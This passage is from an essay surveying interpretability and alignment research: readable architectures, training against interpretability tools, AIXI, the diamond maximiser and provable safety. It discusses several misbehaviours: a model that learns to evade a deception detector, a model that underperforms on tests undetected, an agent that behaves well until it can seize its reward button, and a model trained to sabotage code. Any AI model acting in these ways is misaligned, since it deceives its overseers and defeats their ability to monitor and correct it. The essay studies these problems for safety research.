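Ideally, the constraint would match the world closely enough to improve performance. Some image networks, for example, are constrained to look for the same feature at every position, which helps because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Developers adopted that design because it worked, and they would also adopt a readable design that made training cheaper. However, such a design might speed up AI development before researchers understood the systems well enough to make them safe. This risk was one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy.

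Readable models that will never compete may still be worth building. The same team member regards a hundredfold disadvantage as about one generation of GPT models, and thinks a readable GPT-3 or GPT-4 would still be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same kinds of circuit in larger models. This hope has some support, because dense models made the same mistake with long lists.

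The weakness of this plan is that new abilities may need new mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and a readable GPT-3 might contain no mechanism for this. Researchers could still learn a great deal from it about how language models store facts or keep track of a conversation.

### Training on what interpretability tools find

Developers could also leave a network's design alone and use interpretability tools to control what the network learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in early 2026, proposes this under the name "intentional design". Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

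Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on mathematics problems answered in the style of a pirate. Ordinary gradient descent teaches the model both mathematics and pirate speech. Goodfire uses a tool to divide the update into parts with labels such as "basic arithmetic" or "pirate speech", so that a developer could keep the first and discard the second. The company wants another AI system to eventually make these choices for every training example, following a written set of principles.

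Goodfire reports that simply subtracting the unwanted part of an update eventually fails if the data keep rewarding pirate speech, because the model learns another way to represent it. The company says that other algorithms allow selective learning without working against gradient descent, but that its present techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours. The method also relies on tools for reading ordinary trained networks, so developers cannot control anything those tools miss.

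Many alignment researchers object to training on the output of interpretability tools. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this practice "the Most Forbidden Technique".

Suppose a model could plan a deception in ten ways, and a detector recognises nine of them. At first, the detector would probably catch a deceptive model. If developers then train the model by penalising every plan the detector catches, the model may stop deceiving people or may switch to the tenth way. The detector would report nothing in either case, so developers could no longer use it to tell whether they had fixed the problem.

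Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique fail like this. In its work on hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, it ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model. Because the detector read the copy, the model in training could lower the detector's score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its internal representations. Goodfire says this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the detector still worked on the trained model. The result is encouraging, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the copy does not represent as false. Hallucination also does not involve a plan to evade detection, so the result may not apply to deception.

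Goodfire also suggests using fast tools to guide each training update and a different set of slower, more thorough tools to test the finished model. This would help if the two sets missed different problems. The company concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying these techniques before deciding whether to use them. It suggests that critics oppose even the research because they expect leading companies to adopt the results and damage their own safety tests. The post considers this less likely than critics do, because changing those companies' highly optimised training systems would take a lot of work.

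Byrnes defends using interpretability in training, but only for some kinds of AI. He shares the concern about penalising bad thoughts in ordinary models but thinks human compassion shows that a better arrangement is possible. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside the person's learned model of the world, yet compassion does not usually disappear with age. Byrnes would like to build something similar into advanced AI, but he thinks this needs a theory of which connections between interpretability and reward are safe, and he does not say that Goodfire has found one.

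His example also shows a risk, because people sometimes avoid the news or cross the street so that they don't have to think about someone else's suffering. This reduces their distress without helping anyone. A model might similarly satisfy a detector without changing its plans.

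## Whether readable parts stay readable at scale

The proposals so far all attribute the opacity of AI at least partly to gradient descent or to the networks it trains. Many researchers instead think that any system that has learned enough about the world will be hard to read, whatever its parts are, and that readable parts only look readable while there are few of them. If they are right, building a new foundation would take a great deal of work and produce a different kind of unreadable system.

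### Sprinklers, rain and random strings

Wentworth, who later co-wrote *Natural Latents*, starts the 2022 LessWrong post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the diagram, the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery.

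Suppose that on a summer day there is a 50% chance that the sprinkler runs and, independently, a 20% chance that it rains. The pavement stays dry only if neither happens, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it gets wet 60% of the time. If we find it wet, the probability that it rained is 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three.

If "sprinkler", "rain" and the other names were replaced with random strings, a computer would do the same arithmetic and still get one in three, because the calculation doesn't use the names. The same diagram could describe someone's sleep if "sprinkler" were renamed "room temperature" and "rain" were renamed "exercise".

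Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the quantities inside a model to things in the world, which a name on a diagram does not do. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees, somebody has to test it on trees and on things that resemble them, just as they would test an unlabelled neuron. The daisy recogniser's "petal detector" needed the same kind of test. Wentworth adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody assumes they already understand an unlabelled neuron.

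He is right about the names, but even if they are replaced with random strings, a reader can see from the diagram that the season affects the pavement only through the sprinkler and the rain. Some people who replied to the post call this structural interpretability and treat naming as a separate problem. One of them pointed out that a system built on such a diagram reaches its conclusions by a known procedure, so an inspector knows in advance what sort of computation it performs. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running the same procedure on a diagram hidden in its weights, they would consider it a huge advance, even if they could not name any of the nodes.

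### Five parts or a trillion

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far, because the number of parts matters. A probabilistic program (a model written as code that includes random choices) with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either one.

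M is a thousandth of N in both cases, but M itself has to be small enough for people to manage. Someone who spent a minute on each part could label 5 parts in five minutes and 5,000 in about two working weeks, but a trillion would take nearly two million years of nonstop work. AI systems could do much of the labelling, but people would still need some way to check it.

Byrnes expects the models behind AGI to have billions of nodes and connections inferred from data. He accepts that a program for drawing handwritten characters can be readable, but he worries about a program that models the whole world. Such a program would have to encode that tyres are usually black, when it is bad taste to wear white, and which inequality to try in a certain kind of proof. It might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting program, and he doesn't see how anyone would put English names on the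 hunches of a great mathematician.

A researcher in probabilistic programming was more hopeful, because designers choose which programs the search may consider and can make sure the pieces mean something to people. Bayesian program learning, for example, built characters out of strokes. Another system describes how a quantity changes over time by combining patterns such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. Anyone can understand a description of a shop's ice cream sales as a trend plus a yearly cycle, and adding a sudden change in one year would not make the other two patterns harder to follow.

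Replies to Byrnes also pointed out that large models can stay readable even when no single person understands all of them. Examples are the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for calculating how light forms an image, and a global epidemic simulator. But people wrote all of these models, and each covers a subject that experts had already divided into parts, such as forces, rays of light or infections.

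The reply works only if a search can produce models like these on subjects where the designers don't know the right parts in advance. There is little evidence so far that it can, and OPINE-World's rules became tangled even in a puzzle game. Language models can suggest names for the variables in a program found by search, but someone still has to check each name against the world, as Wentworth would insist.

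### Whether the subject is to blame

In April 2023, an essay on LessWrong criticised the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", which alignment researchers often use to describe neural networks. The essay argues that probably no alternative is much easier to read. Every general intelligence that we know of consists of a huge number of simple units connected together, and matrices of numbers are the easiest of such systems to study. A researcher can look up any weight in an artificial network, change it and run the network again. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection is difficult.

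The essay then attributes the difficulty to what the networks learn. People write about everything that exists, and about many things that don't or couldn't exist. A model that predicts all this text as well as GPT-4 has to represent an understanding of the whole world. The author is therefore highly confident that any such model would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its design.

Brains are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Evolution works by small changes, which suit networks much better than programs, so it might have produced networks even if a better design existed. Similarly, it gave animals legs even though wheels are more efficient on many surfaces. A computer chip is also a huge number of simple units connected together, and people write readable software that runs on it. The history behind Sutton's Bitter Lesson, in which general methods kept overtaking hand-designed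 ones, supports the essay better, but it covers only what people have managed to build, so it doesn't establish what is possible.

One reader replied with a thought experiment about a "pyGPT", a version of ChatGPT that a huge team of skilled programmers has written by hand in Python. It runs a chess engine when a user wants to play chess, and it writes poetry with code that counts syllables and checks rhymes. It also has a long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If a programmer changes "Antarctica" to "Canada", penguins start to appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The program would contain as much knowledge about the world as a language model does, and people could read any part of it. If such a program is possible, a system that covers a vast subject can still be readable, though it will be long.

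Nobody has written pyGPT, and the debate over whether anyone could find such a program relied on a comparison with decision trees. One side argued that if interpretability can succeed at all, the algorithm inside a network must have a readable form, which people could try to build directly. The other side replied that such a form could exist without anyone being able to find it. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are passing a number on, the rest of the calculation is just multiplication and addition. We can therefore convert the network into a decision tree that tests each unit in turn, ends in a simple formula, and gives exactly the same answers. But 160 of these tests could lead to as many as 2^160 formulas, or about 10^48. Nobody could read that tree, and a method that builds trees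 from data would probably never find it.

The optimists reasonably replied that interpretability researchers want the algorithm the network actually uses, not just any equivalent one. They also argued that finding this algorithm can't take an astronomical amount of computation, because gradient descent finds it in a single training run. But gradient descent finds it in the form of weights, and the two sides disagree about how much work it takes to turn those weights into something readable, or to reach the readable version without them.

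The essay's argument requires all models of a given ability to be about equally hard to read. The case for new foundations depends on a much more readable model existing and on a practical search being able to find it. Neither claim has much support at the scale of leading language models, because nobody has a different kind of system with the same abilities to compare them with. Researchers can make that comparison with very small networks.

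### From clock arithmetic to 432 parameters

The best-known success in fully decoding a trained network came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can do this by representing each number as an angle, with 30° for every hour, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. These add up to 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score equal to the cosine of 420° − 30° × c. The score is highest, at 1, when c is 2, and drops to about 0.87 when c is 3. In the network that Nanda's team studied, numbers wrapped round at 113, and the network used several circles at once, which made the right answer stand out more clearly.

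No programmer chose this method, but it is easy to follow once somebody has explained it. Gradient descent can therefore produce a readable mechanism when the subject is simple enough. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a less encouraging example. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks, and researchers have not been able to fully explain most of them.

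ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a list of two, this is the smaller number. ARC built a perfect network for this case by hand, with two neurons. After the network has read both numbers, one neuron holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. Each holds zero if its amount would be negative. For the list 3, 5 these are 2 and 0. The first position scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the second scores 0 − 2 = −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. A trained network with 10 parameters works in much the same way but gets about one list in 13,000 wrong, because pairs of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000.

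Under ARC's strict definition of understanding, an explanation has to predict the network's accuracy from its structure, without simply testing it on examples. ARC then measures, in bits, how much the explanation had to check about the parameters and how much it left unexplained. A full explanation should need no more bits than training used to select the network. Explaining the 10-parameter network took about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for checking that two pairs were nearly equal. ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network as well.

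ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain five of the neurons. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others hold the largest with a different number left out. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the largest when the true largest is left out. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not work out what they do. Readers who took up the challenge have described several more, but do not seem to have produced an explanation that meets ARC's standard.

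ARC used the idea of leaving one item out to design its own 22-neuron network for the same task, and this network is 99% accurate. It is readable and performs better than the trained network, which people cannot fully read even though it is tiny and does a task a child could do. Neither the size of the model nor the difficulty of the task can explain this, so gradient descent seems to add some opacity of its own. The smaller circuits in weight-sparse transformers also suggest this.

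The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hand-built network has more neurons, and the trained one may be hard to read partly because it had to fit everything into 16. ARC also got the idea for its design by studying the trained network. That suggests a compromise in which people train a network with gradient descent, decode the method it learned, and write a clean version. This would only work for large models if decoding became far easier than it is now.

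### Reading large language models

Researchers who study large models usually settle for less than ARC wants. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares the main tools. A linear probe is a simple detector trained to find one chosen concept in a network's internal activity. Probes take little compute, but they may pick up information that the network contains and never uses. Sparse dictionary learning splits the activity into features without anyone choosing them in advance. It takes a lot of compute, and people then have to work out what each feature means. Attribution graphs connect such features into a diagram of how a model arrived at one output. Other methods describe the activity in ordinary sentences, which can express more complicated ideas but sometimes have no basis in what the network is doing.

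Gurnee and colleagues add a tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words a model is disposed to produce, now or later, given its current internal activity. For each layer, they use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each internal number affects the scores of words further on, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. Suppose a layer had only two internal numbers, 3 and 1. If each unit of the first adds an average of 0.5 to the score of "spider" and each unit of the second adds 0.1, "spider" gets 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.6. If the averages for "ant" are 0.1 and 0.4, "ant" gets 0.7, so the lens ranks "spider" higher.

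The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match.

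This is a little like changing where penguins live in pyGPT, since a single edit affects several parts of the model that use the same piece of information. But the edit lasts only while the model processes that text, and it doesn't change the facts stored in the model's weights. The experiments also partly answer Wentworth. The label "spider" comes from the pattern's measured effect on the model's output rather than from anyone's choice, and the change from 8 to 6 shows that the model uses the pattern to work out the number of legs.

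The lens covers only a small part of what goes on in the model. The patterns it can find, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. That share is a poor measure of their importance. When the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different one, the new choice reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. When they instead swapped only the part of the concept outside the J-space, by the same amount, this happened in 5%. Anthropic also found that without the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and recall facts from a passage, but its ability to reason in several steps almost disappeared. Fluent writing evidently depends on processes that the lens doesn't show.

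In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise, and even in later layers some of the words make no sense to the researchers. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. The researchers also don't know how a concept gets into the J-space. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and they found the evidence for a special set of accessible concepts strong, but expected the real set to differ from a list of vocabulary words. One of them, Nanda, who now leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, which matters because Anthropic was studying its own models.

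The most relevant test for alignment involved a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code. Even on ordinary requests where the model's code looked unremarkable, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. This kind of information would have distinguished the two agents in the maze with red doors, and it came from a network trained in the usual way. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew about the sabotage, and they do not claim that the lens would reveal every dangerous plan. If training had reinforced a harmful habit strongly enough, the habit might run automatically, like fluent writing, and never enter the J-space.

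### How these results bear on new foundations

People have less reason to replace ordinary networks as they get better at reading them. The J-lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, while weight-sparse transformers take far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones. If tools that need so little compute could reliably show what a model was pursuing, developers would have the main benefit of transparency without building a new foundation. These tools can't do that yet, but they can already show some of the reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's output, which wasn't possible when MIRI began its search in 2017.

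Failure to read large networks would strengthen the case for new foundations only if it resulted from how developers build them. If people cannot read a network because it contains too much knowledge, they would probably have the same trouble with a program that contains as much. *AlgZoo* helps distinguish these cases because it includes a readable alternative for the same task. Researchers have no such alternative for a leading language model, so failing to decode part of one is weak evidence about gradient descent in particular. Natural latents might help with both networks and programs, since a concept that many different learners share should be easier to recognise in either.

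People may also not need to read the whole system. Byrnes and others favour designs that separate the world-model from the part that decides what is worth pursuing, even if each is hard to read by itself. In the maze example, the second part might contain one entry pointing to node 5,182 of an enormous world-model. Wentworth is right that the node's label would not settle whether it stands for doors or for red things, so someone would still have to find out, but they would have one node to test instead of a trillion.

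## From transparency to alignment

Even if people could read every part of a system and knew exactly which node stood for doors, they would still have to decide what the system should pursue, attach that goal to the right part, and keep it attached as the system learned. For example, the whole definition of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, fits on one line, yet researchers expect that it would seize control of its own reward signal.

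### AIXI, term by term

AIXI acts in numbered cycles until a final cycle, m. In cycle k, it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives this rule for choosing the action:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) ∑(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) ∑(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] ∑(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easier to follow from right to left:

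- q is a program that represents one possible environment. Given AIXI's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. U is the computer that runs it. The condition on q keeps only the programs that reproduce what has happened so far and the future under consideration.
- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the length prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one.
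- Each ∑(or) averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each max picks the action with the best average. They alternate because AIXI will see each result before it has to choose again.
- arg max picks out the present action that leads to the highest expected total.

Suppose AIXI has reached its last cycle and only two programs still fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so it treats them as 80% and 20% likely. It can choose between an action that earns 1 if the shorter program is right and an action that earns 3 if the longer one is right. Each earns nothing otherwise. AIXI takes the first action because its average reward is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the second.

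Hutter regards AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. No computer can run it exactly, because it relies on the length prior, whose weights nobody can calculate in full. A computer could only produce better and better guesses at the right action, with no way to confirm that any guess was correct.

### Why AIXI would take the reward button

AIXI's formula includes rewards but not the reasons people give them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example in which AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. Suppose good work earns one press every ten cycles, so AIXI would earn 100 presses in 1,000 cycles. If it could take over the button in 50 cycles and press it every cycle after that, it would earn 950. AIXI would therefore choose to take over the button, and it might behave well until it had the chance.

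Researchers call this wireheading, after an experiment in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a simple grid world where stepping on a certain tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. It can then make every reward read about 10^16, which is the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely and more than the agent could ever earn through ordinary play.

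*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two quantities that AIXI's formula does not. The inner reward is a person's judgement of the state of the world. The observed reward, which AIXI maximises, is what reaches the agent after any tampering. If the agent rewires its sensor to always report 1, the observed reward is 1 even when the inner reward is 0.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out Ring and Orseau's argument about when an agent would tamper in this way. The argument concerns a "delusion box" that can replace the agent's observations with any others. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward, below 1, that it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box gives a constant reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.5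 and P is 0.8, these bounds are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent uses the box. With the same r, it always uses the box if P exceeds two thirds. Ring and Orseau thought that agents built to seek knowledge instead of reward would not consistently choose the box.

These researchers could predict the failure on paper because AIXI is clearly defined, whereas nobody can work out from a large network's weights what it would do with a reward button. Predicting a failure does not fix it, however. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from the more familiar problem of a reward that measures the wrong thing. Developers can fix a bad measure by writing a better one, but to prevent wireheading they need a design in which the agent has no control over the measurement.

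*Embedded Agency* considers building the button into the agent as a box that judges what people would want. Even if the box punished attempts to modify it, an agent that understood the arrangement would still gain by taking it over. This could be fixed by having the box judge the predicted outcome of each plan before the agent acts, so that the unmodified box must approve any plan to hack it. This only works if the box can recognise good outcomes reliably. If its recognition is merely decent, the agent may find a plan whose outcome the box wrongly judges to be good.

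The repair also requires a prediction that describes the world. AIXI's programs predict only observations and rewards, so the box could evaluate only future camera images.

### The diamond maximiser

*Diamond maximizer*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, turns this into a precise open problem. The task is to specify a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if run on an impossibly large computer. Diamond is measured by how many carbon atoms are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and for how long. Because the goal is so simple, the difficulty can't come only from the complexity of human values.

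Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why we can't simply replace AIXI's reward with a count of diamonds. One of AIXI's programs may contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but AIXI uses only the program's output, and no general rule can find the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. If we rewarded camera images of diamonds instead, AIXI could build a machine to hold pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

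Suppose we allow only world-models written in a format we can fully read. Every hypothesis describes a universe of atoms, each with a number for its type (carbon is 6) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then fully readable too, since it takes only a line or two of code to count the type-6 atoms that have exactly four type-6 neighbours.

This design fails if its builders have the physics wrong. They might have known about atoms but not about protons or quantum mechanics. The agent would see the results of quantum experiments, but none of its hypotheses would describe a quantum world. The simplest remaining explanation would be a gigantic computer, made of the kind of atoms its builders assumed, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict how the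 agent would behave, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds we wanted.

When physicists discovered protons, they kept the concept of carbon and redefined a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, so "carbon" still referred to the same material. Arbital calls the corresponding step for an AI "utility rebinding" and reports no known candidate formula for it. Some of the choices involve values as well as facts. For example, an agent with a goal about carbon that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts towards that goal.

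The same problem could arise long before an AI discovered new physics. Tracking every atom in an aeroplane would be impractical, so a system would model wings when designing the plane and atoms when choosing the alloy. It would sometimes find a more efficient way to represent both. Each of these changes in representation could break the link between the goal and the thing it was supposed to refer to.

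### What a readable world-model would add

Arbital's suggested remedy is a "transparent prior". The agent would consider only hypotheses written in a language that people know how to search but that can still express any pattern a computer could generate. The hypotheses might be diagrams of causes and effects over time. If the agent has seen many pictures labelled "diamond", a program could follow the arrows back from those pictures to their cause and attach the goal to that cause. A machine holding up photographs would no longer satisfy the goal, because the photographs would not be the original cause.

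Another method is to search the model for a concept by describing its structure. Carbon, for example, should appear in any good model as something made of six each of three kinds of smaller things, and able to bond to four others like it in a particular shape. A program could search for this structure again after each revision of the model, without anyone knowing in advance how carbon would be labeled in the new version. Natural latents might serve the same purpose.

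The remedy can fail because a diagram of causes can contain a computer running some other program, and that program may hold the real model of the world. This is the same interpreter problem that modular induction could not solve. The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure what its goal referred to, but it would need a reliable way to identify them. If its goal described them as made of carbon atoms, the same difficulty would return.

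A reader of Arbital's article thought the problem came mostly from the example. The reader argued that defining a goal in terms of atoms is a dead end, and that a system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same ability to find programmers after its model of physics changed. The reader accepted that it was hard to make agents care about things in the world, but found this a strange way to approach it. Language models give the objection some support, since they can discuss diamonds in terms of jewellery, atoms or quantum fields without losing track of the subject. But a model can recognise diamonds in all these settings without pursuing them, so giving it that goal is a separate step.

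### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a way to take that step in a network already trained by gradient descent. The proposal assumes that the network has formed an internal concept of something we want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the network has developed a general-purpose search process, a part that can accept many different goals and return a plan for each. People would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to use the concept as its goal. In the maze with red doors, they would replace "red things" with "doors".

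This would remove the worry that a system's internal target differs from the one it was trained for, because people would set the target directly. They would still have to decide which target to choose. Wentworth himself does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting while the search is still only partly formed.

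One objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is that a system may not have the right kind of search process. A model that can do 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, and most of its skill would then lie in the part that suggested those plans. If that part remained tuned to the old goal, changing the final comparison would achieve little.

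Wentworth answered that good methods of suggesting plans often depend on the environment rather than the goal. To find a way through a maze, for example, a program can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the target. A target three squares east and four squares north is five squares away in a straight line, so the route can't be shorter than that. The same rule works if the target moves. Wentworth also pointed out that people use the same abilities for very different tasks. His colleague had prepared an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas.

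Another commenter used Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search is ordinary code, and a programmer could redirect it to collecting pawns instead of winning. But its evaluation estimates who is likely to win, and its tables of solved endgames record wins, losses and draws, so neither would help much with collecting pawns. For this reason, the commenter expected retargeted systems to lose to specialised ones. A defender of the plan replied that an AI able to do almost anything must be general enough to take on new goals, and that a somewhat inefficient system could still be useful if developers had retargeted all its important rivals too.

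The argument assumes that people would recognise a search process if they saw one. *Searching for Search* gives reasons to doubt this, because search algorithms may be far more varied than the familiar examples and researchers know little about which ones networks learn. Editing a concept seems feasible, since Anthropic's researchers have already changed several of Claude's answers at once by swapping the concept of one country for another, but finding the part that turns a goal into a plan would be harder.

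A transparent foundation could avoid much of this difficulty. Another commenter observed that the method also works if programmers write the search themselves, because they then know where it is and how to set its goal. They would still have to find the right concept in a learned world-model and decide how it applies in cases nobody had foreseen. They would also need to keep the system safe before it had learned that concept, when there would be nothing to attach the goal to.

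### Bounding the optimisation inside

All of this assumes that people know where the planning happens. In its 2018 update, MIRI told prospective recruits that its work might help settle whether there is a "loophole-free way to upper-bound the amount of optimization" inside an optimiser. Nate Soares, who wrote the update, did not say how MIRI would measure that amount or what an answer would look like, but a simple attempt to set such a bound shows why loopholes matter.

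We can measure how much optimisation a search does by how many random candidates someone would need to try, on average, to find one as good as its result. If that takes 1,024 tries, the search has done 10 bits of optimisation, since 2^10 is 1,024. Suppose we limit a system to 10 bits. This is a real limit if the candidates are routes through a maze. But if the candidates are programs, the chosen program might itself search through a billion routes every time it runs, and so do much more than 10 bits of optimisation. A plan with the single step "ask a more powerful AI" would get around the limit in the same way.

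A limit on total computing time has no such loophole but is too crude. A billion steps might be enough to sort a company's records or to plan a theft, so a limit that allows the first could also allow the second. Levin search is simple enough to explain in a paragraph and has an exact bound on how long it takes to find a program, but the bound doesn't show whether that program has goals.

### Why short programs may contain agents

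A preference for short programs may even favour planners. Suppose a system has to choose one of eight actions in each of 10,000 situations. A table of the right actions needs 3 bits per situation, or 30,000 bits. A program that models the environment and searches for actions that serve a goal might need only 5,000. The length prior then gives the planner 2^25,000 times as much weight as the table. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about trained networks, which also tend towards compact solutions.

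Planning takes time, and Levin search penalises slow programs, but the penalty is too small to make it prefer the table. Its time bound grows with 2^ℓ × t, so taking a million times as many steps adds the same penalty as making the program 20 bits longer. The planner saves 25,000 bits, which far outweighs this. A much heavier penalty on time would work better, but it would also rule out many useful programs.

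If a planner is written in clear code, a reviewer can find the loop that compares actions and read the goal it uses. Arbital describes a harder case, in which a program predicts AIXI's observations by simulating a large universe where an intelligent civilisation evolves and tries to predict them. The laws of such a universe might be very short. To find the diamonds in this program's model of our world, people would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts.

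The civilisation might also have reasons to mislead. It could predict correctly for a long time, then give false predictions when an important decision depended on them. Arbital credits a related argument to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. If an AI can reason about distant superintelligences, those superintelligences could commit to simulating many AIs in its position. The AI might conclude that it is probably in one of those simulations, where the superintelligences could choose what caused its observations.

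It is hard to say how much weight such programs would have. A program that simulates another universe needs extra bits to specify where in it to read off the predictions. But a program that simulates our own universe must also specify the camera's location, and nobody can calculate which program would be shorter. The civilisation would also have to work out that someone was using the length prior, and care about the result.

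Computing time is a better answer to the problem of a simulated civilisation in any system people could build. If the simulation took 10^120 steps, Levin search would penalise it only as much as about 400 extra bits of program length, but no real computer would finish running it. The simulated civilisation is therefore mainly a problem for the theory of ideal agents. Ordinary planners are the practical worry, especially for proposals to compress data into standalone world-models, which depend on the model having no goals of its own.

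### Proof instead of inspection

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees that hold whether or not anyone can understand the AI's inner workings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes systems with three parts. A world-model mathematically describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world-model.

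For example, suppose the specification for a home battery is that its charge must always stay between 10% and 90%. According to the world-model, each minute of charging adds at most 3 percentage points, each minute of discharging removes at most 3, and the charge doesn't change at rest. A neural network controls the battery, but a simple program blocks charging above 87% and discharging below 13%. If the charge is within the limits now, it will be within them a minute later, because charging from 87% can reach only 90% and discharging from 13% can reach only 10%. The same reasoning applies to every following minute, so we can show, without understanding the network, that the battery will always stay within the limits.

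But an old battery may lose charge while it rests. At 10%, the program would let the battery rest, and a minute later the charge would be below the limit. The proof would still be valid, but only for a battery that holds its charge. The diamond maximiser with the wrong physics has the same weakness on a larger scale.

Guarantees can also be probabilistic. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million according to the world-model, but there is a 1% chance that the world-model is wrong in some important way. The proof by itself then limits the real chance only to about 1%. Better evidence for the world-model would lower this limit far more than a better proof would. Designers can also build uncertainty into the world-model, or have the system stop when its observations disagree with the model's predictions. Both measures help most with errors the designers expect.

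The specification can be wrong too. A requirement like "between 10% and 90%" is easy to write, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people that covers everything a powerful AI might do.

### Safeguarded AI and the Signal proofs

The largest public test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and directed by Dalrymple until 2026. The original plan was to build tools for writing world-models and proofs, develop AI that could use them, and demonstrate the results in practice. Nine teams began work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one team wanted to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where operators had not adopted learned controllers because the controllers lacked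 safety guarantees.

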